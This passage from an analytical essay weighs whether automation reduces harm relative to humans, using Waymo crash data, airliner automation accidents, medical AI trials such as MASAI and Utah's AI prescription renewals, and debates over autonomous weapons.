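Waymo answers that safety researchers routinely combine different versions of a technology, and that it tests each release before use. Its results have also been fairly steady. Earlier studies found its cars' crash rate to be 64 percent below that of human drivers in 2017 and 55 percent below in 2024, and the IIHS took its own figure of 68 percent as a sign that Waymo was maintaining safety as the technology changed. So most updates have probably not made the cars much less safe.

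Miles driven on earlier software are therefore some evidence of how safe the cars are now, though weaker evidence than the same number of miles on the current software. Injuries can also reveal a bad update much sooner than deaths. In 14 million miles, human drivers in the IIHS cities would have about 21 injury crashes and Waymo's cars about four. If an update made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, the rise would be obvious within a month. But a flaw that appears only in rare conditions could still go unnoticed.

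### Extra traffic

A lower crash rate reduces total harm only if robotaxis replace enough human driving. Waymo argues that total mileage would have to rise by more than 80 percent before its cars caused an overall increase in crashes, which it considers unrealistic. This understates its case, because if its cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile, they could drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes rose.

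But not every Waymo mile replaces a human one. Some passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a train or stayed at home, and the miles that a car drives empty take nobody anywhere. The effect per million Waymo miles, using the IIHS rates, is:

change in crashes = 1.28 − 4.06 × (human miles replaced per Waymo mile)

Total crashes fall if each Waymo mile replaces more than about 0.32 miles of human driving, and injury crashes fall if it replaces more than 0.19. Koopman says about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven empty. If so, and if each passenger mile replaces at most one mile of human driving, about 63 percent of passenger miles must replace human driving for total crashes to fall, and about 38 percent for injury crashes to fall. For serious injuries, the share is only about 10 percent, based on Waymo's own figure. Extra traffic could therefore cancel the reduction in minor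 collisions fairly easily, but it is much less likely to cancel the reduction in serious injuries.

The thresholds are lower when passengers switch from Uber or Lyft, whose drivers also travel empty between rides. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* cites a report that Waymos spend nearly 15 percent more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do, and add tens of thousands of miles of traffic a day. It also criticizes crash figures for leaving out the dangers of Waymos that park in bike lanes or block emergency vehicles, as in the San Francisco power cut.

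## Whether the argument holds in aviation and medicine

City driving has five features that let researchers compare driverless cars with human drivers at tolerable risk. Other safety-critical work may lack some of them.

| Test | How driverless taxis meet it |
|---|---|
| Many similar events | Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week through the same kinds of junction |
| Countable outcomes | A crash is obvious at once, and operators have to report it |
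| A human baseline | Police records show how often people crash in the same cities |
| A limited operating domain | The cars keep to certain areas and can stay off roads they handle badly |
| A fairly safe fallback | A car in difficulty can usually stop, though it may block an ambulance |

The first three tests determine whether it is possible to find out if the machine does less harm than a person. The last two limit the damage in the meantime. A machine that passes all five may still be worse than the person it replaces, but a fair trial would show this. The tests apply to individual decisions, because an airliner or a hospital depends on thousands of different ones.

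### Four generations of airliner

Jet airliners have become far safer as computers have taken over more of the flying. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026) sorts the aircraft into four generations by technology.

| Generation | In service from | New technology | Fatal accidents per million flights, latest ten-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early autopilots | 2.45 |
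| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots, automatic throttles | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1988 | Electronic controls that stop pilots from exceeding safe limits | 0.04 |

Automation explains only part of this fall. The averages cover different periods, with the first generation's ending in the early 1980s and the second's in the late 2000s, when few of those jets were still flying. Airbus also credits regulation, training and safety culture. In the 1980s, for example, airlines began to train crews to share information and question each other's decisions, which would have made older jets safer too.

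The third and fourth generations flew during the same ten years, so comparing them is fairer. But Airbus aircraft made 79 percent of fourth-generation flights in 2025, and two of the company's choices favour that generation. It puts the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice in that decade, in the third generation with older 737s. It also leaves out the Boeing 787 crash that killed 260 people in June 2025, because investigators had not yet found the cause. If each generation made roughly 150 million flights over the decade, the published rates imply about 21 fatal accidents for the third and six for the fourth. Counting the two MAX crashes and the 787 crash in the fourth generation would change those totals to 19 and nine. The newer jets would still be about twice as safe, rather than three and a half times as safe.

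The accidents that engineers meant to prevent became rarer, which is better evidence that the technology helped. The third generation of aircraft introduced map displays and terrain warnings, and crashes in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground were 87 percent rarer than in the second. Loss of control in flight was 91 percent rarer in the fourth generation, whose computers can block a command that would stall the aircraft.

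During this period, airlines also removed the flight engineer, who had managed the engines, fuel and electrical systems on many early jets. Computers took over most of that work, and in 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that two pilots could fly the new jets safely. Accident rates kept falling. This is the best precedent in aviation for replacing people, because it shows that a smaller crew with better machines can be safer than a larger one. It doesn't show that removing one of the last two pilots would also be safe, because with two pilots, each still had someone to notice a mistake.

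### New ways to make a mistake

Automated cockpits have caused accidents of their own. On the Airbus A320, pilots could set a descent as either an angle or a speed. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, lists three times crews seem to have confused the two. In 1988, an A320 approaching Gatwick almost landed three miles short of the runway. In 1990, near San Diego, a pilot set a descent of 3,000 feet per minute instead of 3.0 degrees, and the crew caught the error only after the aircraft had dropped well below the proper path. In 1992, a crew approaching Strasbourg apparently selected 3,300 feet per minute instead of 3.3 degrees, and the aircraft crashed.

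An investigator could label all three events as pilot error, but pilots could not make this error until designers put two kinds of descent on one control. The two near misses before Strasbourg revealed the new failure before it caused harm, which is why a field needs to count more than just accidents.

### Air France 447

An Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board crashed into the sea on the night of 1 June 2009. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, published its final report in 2012, after an underwater robot recovered the flight recorders from the seabed.

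The captain left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots took over. About eight minutes later, at 35,000 feet, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The computers received conflicting readings, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall.

Nothing else was wrong with the aircraft. If the pilots had kept the nose and engine power roughly where they were, it would probably have flown on until the readings returned, which took about a minute. But the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up.

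A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The aircraft then slowed so much that the computers treated the readings behind the warning as invalid, and the warning stopped. When the pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning resumed. He may have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the problem.

The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, too late to work out what had happened. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than three minutes later, and everyone on board died.

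Bainbridge had warned about this kind of handover in 1983. Neither co-pilot had trained for unreliable airspeed or manual flying at high altitude. But the BEA looked at more than a dozen earlier flights on which similar Airbus jets had lost their airspeed readings, and all of those crews had kept control. The crash therefore does not show that pilots usually fail at such handovers.

The accident can be used to argue for or against replacing pilots. Now that engineers know about this failure, a program could hold the nose and power steady without being startled. But to do without pilots, engineers would also have to anticipate failures that have not happened yet. The 1996 Birgenair crash, which Gawron also lists, probably began with a blocked airspeed tube too. That crew received one warning that they were flying too fast and another that they were about to stall.

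### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the two 737 MAX crashes, the automation kept acting on false information while the pilots tried to overrule it.

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some steep manoeuvres. To make the aircraft handle like its predecessors, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became too large. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail surface about four times as far with each activation. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. It could also activate again a few seconds after the pilots corrected it.

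Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual with the agreement of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within about four seconds. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had described the result as catastrophic.

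In October 2018 Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, fitted one of its MAX jets with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew, who had a third pilot in the cockpit, cut power to the motor that moved the tail surface and reached their destination. On the flight after that, on 29 October, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed over to the first officer, who did not counter it strongly enough. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

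Boeing then told airlines how to respond. On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX just after take-off. The crew cut the power to the motor, as Boeing had advised. But the engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail surface by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

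Regulators grounded the fleet of nearly 400 aircraft. In Boeing's redesign, MCAS compares readings from both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too large, and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls.

These crashes belong under N in the harm equation because earlier 737s had nothing like MCAS. The day before the first crash, people prevented the same accident, a recovery that crash statistics would not include. A fully automatic aircraft that relied on the same sensor would have had the same problem. But the crashes are not evidence that automation makes flying more dangerous overall. Fourth-generation jets made around 21 million flights in 2025. If automation accounted for the entire difference in fatal accident rates between the third and fourth generations, it would have prevented about two fatal accidents that year. Even a quarter of that effect would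 prevent five in a decade.

### One pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, so that airlines could carry fewer pilots on long flights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to find out whether this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on interviews, a survey and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators, and considered solo periods of two to two and a half hours.

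The hardest problem was noticing that the pilot at the controls had fallen ill. In one simulation study, a colleague in the next seat took an average of 90 seconds to notice. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors were less accurate, especially when the pilot was only partly impaired. Software can detect strange commands, but a healthy pilot may give no commands for a long time during a quiet cruise, so a lack of commands doesn't show that the pilot is ill.

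Waking the other pilot takes time as well. People can think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking. The simulator experiment found no such effect on the crews' performance, but it had few participants. Pilots considered it unrealistic to wait for a fixed recovery period in an emergency, particularly if the captain was the one waking up. Crews said they had difficulty working together again after an interrupted rest.

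A solo pilot also has nobody to check settings and decisions. The researchers found no technology or procedure that made up for this. The pilot cannot leave to use the toilet either, and healthy pilots go about every two hours.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". This is weaker than a finding that flying with one pilot is more dangerous. They could not judge how well the new systems would help because the manufacturers had not given them details. Still, a company that wants to remove a safeguard should have to supply the evidence, and the manufacturers had not done so.

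Air France 447 is a problem for both sides. Two pilots were at the controls and neither corrected the other, so having a second pilot does not guarantee that errors are caught. But the proposal would make a resting pilot the main backup for a solo one, and on Air France 447 the resting captain came back within two minutes and still could not understand the situation.

EASA wants more research and new cockpit technology before it recommends reduced-crew operations, according to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025). FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit* reports that the agency does not expect a decision on new rules before the end of the decade. Meanwhile, it is preparing requirements for AI in particular kinds of aviation work (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

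In September 2026 the US FAA stopped granting exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets designed for two. National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* reports that these jets had about twice the accident rate of other Citations when both were flown by one pilot. This is limited evidence that taking a pilot out of a cockpit built for two is riskier than designing a cockpit for one. However, the FAA also found falsified checks and poor training among the exemption holders, and it did not compare one pilot with two in the same aircraft.

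### Which flying decisions pass

| Decision | Similar events | Countable outcomes | Human baseline | Limited domain | Safe fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn of terrain or prevent a stall | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, two pilots |
| Cruise with one pilot awake | Yes, but emergencies are rare | Partly | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Fly passengers with no pilot on board | Yes, but emergencies are rare | Too few deaths | Recoveries mostly uncounted | Only on chosen routes | No |

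The argument holds for warnings and stall protection because they do one job and pilots remain available, although MCAS shows that a narrow job is not enough if the pilots don't know about the system. It fails for flights with no pilot, mainly because they lack a safe fallback when an airliner is in trouble and has to keep flying until it reaches a runway, whatever has broken.

It also fails because fatal accidents are so rare. By the rule that gave the distance driverless cars would need, showing with 95 percent confidence that pilotless jets are at least as safe as the fourth generation would take:

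3.0 ÷ 0.04 per million flights = 75 million flights without a fatal accident

The world's fourth-generation jets would take more than three and a half years to make that many flights. A trial fleet of 100 aircraft, each making four flights a day, would take about 500 years.

Counting malfunctions instead of deaths would be much quicker. Holbrook and colleagues report that pilots deal with a malfunction on about a fifth of flights. If 1,000 airliners carried a program that recorded what it would have done, without controlling anything, they would encounter about 292,000 malfunctions a year. Earlier figures suggested that a machine that missed one vital intervention in 157,000 could cancel the benefit of removing pilot error. To rule out a miss rate that high, the program would have to handle about 471,000 malfunctions without a dangerous mistake, which would take 1,000 aircraft about 19 months.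 Experts would have to judge what would have happened on each flight, and simulators would have to supply the emergencies too rare to occur in that time.

A smaller trial could settle most of the dispute over solo flying in the cruise. Manufacturers would provide their systems, and researchers would randomly assign several hundred crews to fly simulated nights with one or two pilots at the controls. Some pilots would fake an illness, and some flights would include a failure like the one on Air France 447. If a monitoring system took much longer than 90 seconds to notice, or newly woken pilots made more serious errors, the proposal would fail. If neither happened, airlines could try it on cargo flights with the second pilot awake just outside the cockpit.

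### How many deaths medical error causes

Medicine has its own version of the 94 percent figure. In 2016 Martin Makary and Michael Daniel of Johns Hopkins University published *Medical error—the third leading cause of death in the US* in the BMJ. They estimated that errors in hospitals kill 251,454 Americans a year, which would put error behind only heart disease and cancer as a cause of death.

"Medical error—the third leading cause of death in the US" (2016) estimates that medical error kills about 251,000 hospital patients a year. The figure comes from averaging four earlier estimates of how often hospital patients died from preventable harm, which gave 0.71 percent, and multiplying this by the 35.4 million hospital admissions of 2013. Three of the four studies recorded only about 35 deaths in total. Their researchers were measuring how often care harmed patients and had not set out to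 establish how many would have lived with better care.

Kaveh Shojania and Mary Dixon-Woods objected in *BMJ Quality & Safety* in 2017 that the total was implausible. About 700,000 people die in American hospitals each year, so error would have to cause more than a third of those deaths. Reviewers in England examined the records of 3,400 patients who had died in hospital and judged that 3.6 percent of the deaths were probably avoidable. Benjamin Rodwin and colleagues combined studies of this kind in 2020 and estimated about 22,000 preventable hospital deaths a year in the United States, less than a tenth of Makary and Daniel's number. Only about 7,000 of those patients would otherwise have been likely to live more than three months.

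The lower estimates are more credible because reviewers examined individual deaths, although they could use only what the records contained. Makary and Daniel were right that death certificates miss medical errors, because they have no code for them. The lower estimates also cover only hospitals. For all of American medicine, Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people a year, more than half of them through mistakes about fifteen conditions.

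None of these totals measures what a machine could prevent. A hospital can harm a patient by having too few nurses or losing a test result, and a diagnostic program would prevent neither. But the concentration in fifteen conditions supports the case for automation, because it suggests that narrow systems, which are the easiest to test, could achieve a lot.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

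Breast screening has produced some of the best evidence for automation in medicine. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could replace one of them in most cases.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with the help of AI. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

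| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed after a missed or clear screening, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group had 44 percent fewer readings to do. The most important result, in the second row of the table, comes from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026). It covers interval cancers, which screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. If the AI had led radiologists to overlook dangerous tumours, their number should have risen.

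The rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, was 12 percent lower in the AI group, though the true effect could be anything from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise. This narrowly met the standard the researchers had set in advance, which was to accept AI if they could rule out a rise of more than 20 percent. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or large (38 against 48).

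It is unclear how much the extra detections help. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. On these figures, most of the additional cancers would not have been discovered in the next two years without AI. Some would have been found at a later screening, so AI gave those women earlier treatment. Others might have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused illness and treating them did harm for no benefit. The rise in sensitivity doesn't show how many cancers were in each group, because overdiagnosed cancers also count as correct detections.

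*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, takes the optimistic view because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Sánchez is more cautious because the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. The cautious view is better supported for now, since a small invasive tumour can grow too slowly to cause harm.

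MASAI is strong evidence that software can replace a second radiologist for most mammograms. A person still read every image, so the trial did not test replacing both radiologists.

### Computerised prescribing

Hospitals began to replace handwritten prescriptions with computer orders largely to prevent errors, since computer orders avoid illegible handwriting and the system can warn about allergies. In a 2005 study in *JAMA*, Ross Koppel and colleagues examined one such system at a large teaching hospital in Philadelphia. They interviewed staff, followed doctors and nurses at work, and surveyed 261 junior doctors. They identified 22 ways in which the system made medication errors more likely.

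Some errors came from the display. The system listed the doses that the pharmacy kept in stock, and doctors mistook these for recommended doses. If the pharmacy stocked 10-milligram tablets, a doctor might assume that 10 milligrams was the usual minimum, even if patients normally needed 20 or 30. A doctor might also have to go through up to 20 screens to see all of one patient's drugs. Ordering a new dose did not cancel the old one, so a patient could receive both.

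The study showed how new errors arose but not whether patients were worse off, because it did not count errors under the old paper system. In another 2005 study, Yong Han and colleagues counted deaths among 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals to a children's hospital in Pittsburgh. The death rate was 2.8 percent before the computer system was introduced and 6.6 percent in the five months afterwards. Staff could no longer order drugs before an ambulance arrived, and nurses and doctors spent more time at computers and less at the bedside.

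The comparison was between two periods, so something else may have changed. A children's hospital in Seattle introduced the same software with more preparation, and deaths did not rise. One at Stanford later reported a 20 percent fall in deaths after installing a system from the same company. The same kind of software therefore increased harm in one hospital and perhaps reduced it in another, depending on how people arranged the work around it, which a test of the software alone would not have shown.

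### Diagnosing and prescribing without a doctor

A few systems already make medical decisions with no doctor involved. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised one that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic damage. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the pictures, and the software decides whether the patient needs an eye specialist. Sánchez reviews a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which the software detected 87.2 percent of those with the eye disease and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of those without it.

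The automated eye-screening system misses about one case in eight. It could still reduce harm if many patients would otherwise never have their eyes examined, but it would be a poor replacement for a specialist who misses fewer cases. The right human baseline therefore depends on what would have happened to the patient without the system.

Utah has gone further. Since January 2026, a company called Doctronic has used AI there to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, at $4 each. One of its founders called the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor". The patient answers questions online, and the AI either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. The list leaves out painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, company doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class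 of drug before the pharmacy receives them, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, doctors see only the cases the AI passes to them.

The evidence so far does not support that claim. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the company's doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. So in about 65 of every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended renewal and the doctor disagreed. Some of these cases were probably differences of opinion rather than dangers. But the doctors worked for the company and could see what the AI had recommended, which tends to increase agreement.

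By the end of September, patients had made 2,317 requests and the AI had completed fewer than 600, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The company reports 97 percent agreement with doctors and no harm to patients. Ten volunteer clinicians are reviewing the results for the state. In 13 renewals, both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. Even if 600 renewals harmed nobody, the true risk of harm could be as high as one in 200.

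Doctors' organisations have objected to Utah's AI prescription pilot. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the state's medical licensing board to press for physician oversight, and *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the board wants the state to halt the pilot. The organisations' members do the work that the AI would take over, but they have a specific concern about what data it can access. Researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, write that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require regular blood tests, and Doctronic's public documents do not show that the AI can read the results.

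Passing a case to a doctor is a limited fallback because it is safe only if the system can detect that something is wrong. The autopilot on Air France 447 detected bad airspeed readings and handed control to the pilots, but MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX did not detect its bad readings and kept operating. An AI that never receives a patient's abnormal blood test would likewise continue without referring the case to a doctor.

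The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) responds that, in ordinary practice, a covering clinician often works through a queue of renewals with little review of recent tests. If so, the AI might be safer than the doctors it replaces, even with its blind spots. But the memorandum acknowledges that national data on how carefully doctors review renewals are limited, so neither side can show what the human error rate is.

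### Which medical decisions pass

| Decision | Similar events | Countable outcomes | Human baseline | Limited domain | Safe fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one or two readers for a mammogram | Yes | Yes, within two years | Yes | Yes | Yes, a radiologist reads it |
| Screen for diabetic eye disease | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it varies by clinic | Yes | Yes, a specialist |
| Renew a routine prescription | Yes | Partly | Not measured | Yes | Only if the AI sees the danger |
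| Diagnose any patient who asks | No, cases vary widely | Often late or never | Disputed | No | Depends on the illness |

Using AI to choose readers for mammograms passes the tests, and a large trial has shown that it does at least as well as the old arrangement on the main measure. Automated screening for eye disease also passes, though its value depends on the patients it reaches. General diagnosis without a doctor fails most of the tests. A patient who receives the wrong diagnosis may recover anyway, go to another clinic or die years later, and in each case the machine's operator may never learn of the error. High scores on written cases don't solve this, because whoever wrote the case has already chosen the relevant facts.

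The Swedish researchers can answer many of the remaining questions about breast screening by following the same women. If AI found dangerous cancers early, the AI group should have fewer cancers in later screening rounds. If the total in that group stays higher than in the other group for many years, some of the additional cancers were probably overdiagnosed. Letting software clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist would need a new trial, again with interval cancers as the main outcome.

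AI prescription renewal needs to be tested in a randomised trial, which Utah's pilot was not designed to be. The trial would randomly assign patients who ask for a renewal to the AI or to their usual clinic. Researchers who did not know the assignments would record emergency visits, dangerous drug combinations, overdue blood tests and days without medicine. Days without medicine matter because a slow clinic can also harm patients. If 1 percent of patients under usual care have a serious problem within six months, the trial would need about 7,700 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 1.5 percent. At the rate of Utah's first nine months, enrolling them would take about five years, so several states would have to take part.

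## Whether the argument holds for military decisions

Pilots and doctors try to keep everyone in their care alive, so an avoidable death usually means that something went wrong. Soldiers may kill lawfully, and even a correct decision to fire can kill bystanders. This makes it harder to define a machine's error in war. It also means that a machine can make fewer errors and still lead to more deaths.

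### Arkin's argument

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known case for autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human instruction. His paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* argues that they could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A frightened soldier who cannot tell whether an approaching figure is armed may shoot first to stay alive. A robot has no life to protect, so its commander can have it wait and move closer, even if it might be destroyed. It has no desire for revenge when a soldier on its side dies. It can also combine information from many sensors faster than a person can, and report crimes by soldiers it works alongside.

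Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes mainly from a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10 percent admitted hitting or kicking civilians, or damaging their property, when it wasn't necessary. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels.

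In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin calls being human "the weakest point in the kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. He writes that if robots could do better, there might be a moral duty to use them. His laboratory, which the US Army partly funded, had tested a prototype only in simulation. In *Counterpoint* (2015), he recommends limiting the robots to narrow missions, such as countering snipers, in wars between states. He wants them to work alongside soldiers, who could override them, and supports a moratorium until research shows whether they would save civilians.

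The survey supports the claim that angry soldiers behave worse, though it doesn't measure how many civilians die as a result. A robot that never gets angry could prevent a revenge killing, but it will still destroy the wrong building if someone gives it the wrong coordinates.

### What critics reply

In *Robots and respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow points out that recognising a weapon is not enough to identify a lawful target. In some places men carry rifles as a matter of honour, and a badly wounded soldier, whom the law protects, may look just like one lying in ambush. Judging how many civilian deaths an attack would justify also requires understanding how much the attack matters to the war. Sparrow thought these judgements would take human-level intelligence. Improvements in AI since 2016 have weakened this objection, but greater intelligence cannot make up for facts the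 machine has not been given.

Arkin suggests that a robot could let a person watch its reasoning and step in. Others have proposed that it call for help when it is unsure. Sparrow answers that recognising a hard case takes as much judgement as deciding one, and that waiting for a person gives up the speed that armies want.

Sparrow also rejects Arkin's standard, which is that robots need only do better than soldiers. A soldier who carelessly kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters can't excuse this by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. Sparrow thinks the standard is good enough only for someone who believes that the number of deaths is all that matters. If villagers say they would prefer robots to badly trained troops, he adds, their consent means little, because the army has threatened them with one or the other. He is right about consent, but the villagers would still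 have a good reason to prefer whichever kills fewer of them.

Sparrow's deepest objection is about respect. Following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he argues that even in war a person who kills must treat the victim as a person, and that when a robot selects the victim, nobody has decided that this individual should die. He admits that the objection is weaker if the robot is only a tool of whoever sent it, but he still favours a ban. The objection may also rule out much ordinary warfare, since a gunner who shells a distant position doesn't consider the individuals there either.

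Both men accept that the task is easier in some settings. Submarines, combat aircraft and tanks are hard to confuse with civilian objects, and Sparrow allows that machines might identify them more reliably than people do.

### Why harm in war is hard to count

Most targeting decisions fail at least two of the five tests that driverless taxis pass, because they lack countable outcomes and a human baseline to compare against. Governments disagree about which targets were correct and often about how many people died. They also keep the records secret. The US military, for example, published only a short summary of its review of the Patriot missile system's performance in Iraq and classified the full report.

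Opponents also adapt. Unlike children crossing a road, soldiers try to disguise what they are. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) notes that an attacking pilot would probably prefer to fly in a civilian air corridor if that confused the target. A weapon's good record against past opponents may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will work against one who has studied it.

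Automation can also change how often an army attacks. Sparrow warns that governments may go to war more readily when fewer of their own soldiers are at risk. During a war, software that prepares targets quickly lets commanders strike more of them.

### Fewer errors per strike, more deaths

The harm equation assumed a constant amount of activity. To allow for more strikes, multiply the result by the increase:

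harm after = (strikes after ÷ strikes before) × (harm before − R + L + N)

Suppose an army makes 100 strikes a month, 10 percent of them hit the wrong target, and each wrong strike kills ten civilians. That is 100 deaths. The army then adopts targeting software. For every 100 strikes, it prevents 60 of these deaths (R), fails to prevent 5 that staff used to prevent (L) and causes 5 of a new kind (N). Deaths fall to 50, so the software has halved the harm from errors. But if the army now makes 300 strikes a month, the number of deaths is:

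3 × (100 − 60 + 5 + 5) = 150

If the error rate halves but the number of strikes more than doubles, there are more mistaken strikes than before. The total harm is greater still if correct strikes also kill bystanders. The table is based on the assumption of one such death per correct strike.

| | Strikes | Wrong strikes | Civilians killed by wrong strikes | Civilians killed by correct strikes | Total |
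|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff choose targets | 100 | 10 | 100 | 90 | 190 |
| Software, same number of strikes | 100 | 5 | 50 | 95 | 145 |
| Software, three times as many | 300 | 15 | 150 | 285 | 435 |

Total harm would also include the fighters killed on both sides.

A defender of the software could answer that a more intense campaign ends the war sooner. In this example, the faster campaign would kill fewer civilians overall if it shortened the war by more than about 56 percent. That is possible, but an army usually attacks its clearest targets first, so the extra 200 strikes may well have a higher error rate than the first 100.

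### USS Vincennes: a crew misreads correct data

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighter jets also used. An operator on the ship picked up a signal of the kind Iranian F-14 fighters sent. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, and the ship never picked it up again, but the crew labelled the airliner an F-14.

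The ship's Aegis radar system correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed, but one sailor reported several times that it was descending towards the ship and speeding up. The officer advising the captain could have checked this on his console but did not. The captain fired two missiles when the aircraft was nine miles away, killing all 290 people on board, as Time's *blaming men not machines* reported.

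Medical experts who advised the investigators suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress expect an attack and reject information that doesn't fit. Arkin uses the case to show what a machine would avoid. A program would have read the altitude correctly, but it might still have fired. Aegis could not identify aircraft types, and crews had standing guidance to treat everything that took off from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". The airliner was also heading for the ship and did not answer warnings.

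The general in charge of US forces in the region thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal, but the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it probably made no difference. If the chairman was right, a machine with the same orders could have made the same decision. The chairman also recommended that the ship's large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which would help a crew without replacing it.

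### Patriot: a crew trusts a faulty system

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the software in Patriot, an American system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, misidentified two friendly aircraft. It classified a British Tornado as a radar-seeking missile and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Patriot units shot down both aircraft, killing three crew members.

In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) traces the shootings to decisions made years earlier. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers did not fully correct this and trainers did not teach crews about it. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system without question, which encouraged automation bias. Hawley warns against blaming operators too much for doing what the Army had trained them to do.

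American Patriot units took part in 11 engagements, and two of them, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, counted 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, so the same two errors amount to only about one friendly aircraft shot down per 20,000 flights. Even a tiny error rate per flight was dangerous because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged.

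Patriot also stopped eight of the nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and probably the ninth. Nobody knows how many people those missiles would have killed, so we can't tell whether the automation killed more people than it saved. The board wanted operators to have more control, but it also found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Giving operators more control would prevent few mistakes if they had no better information than the software.

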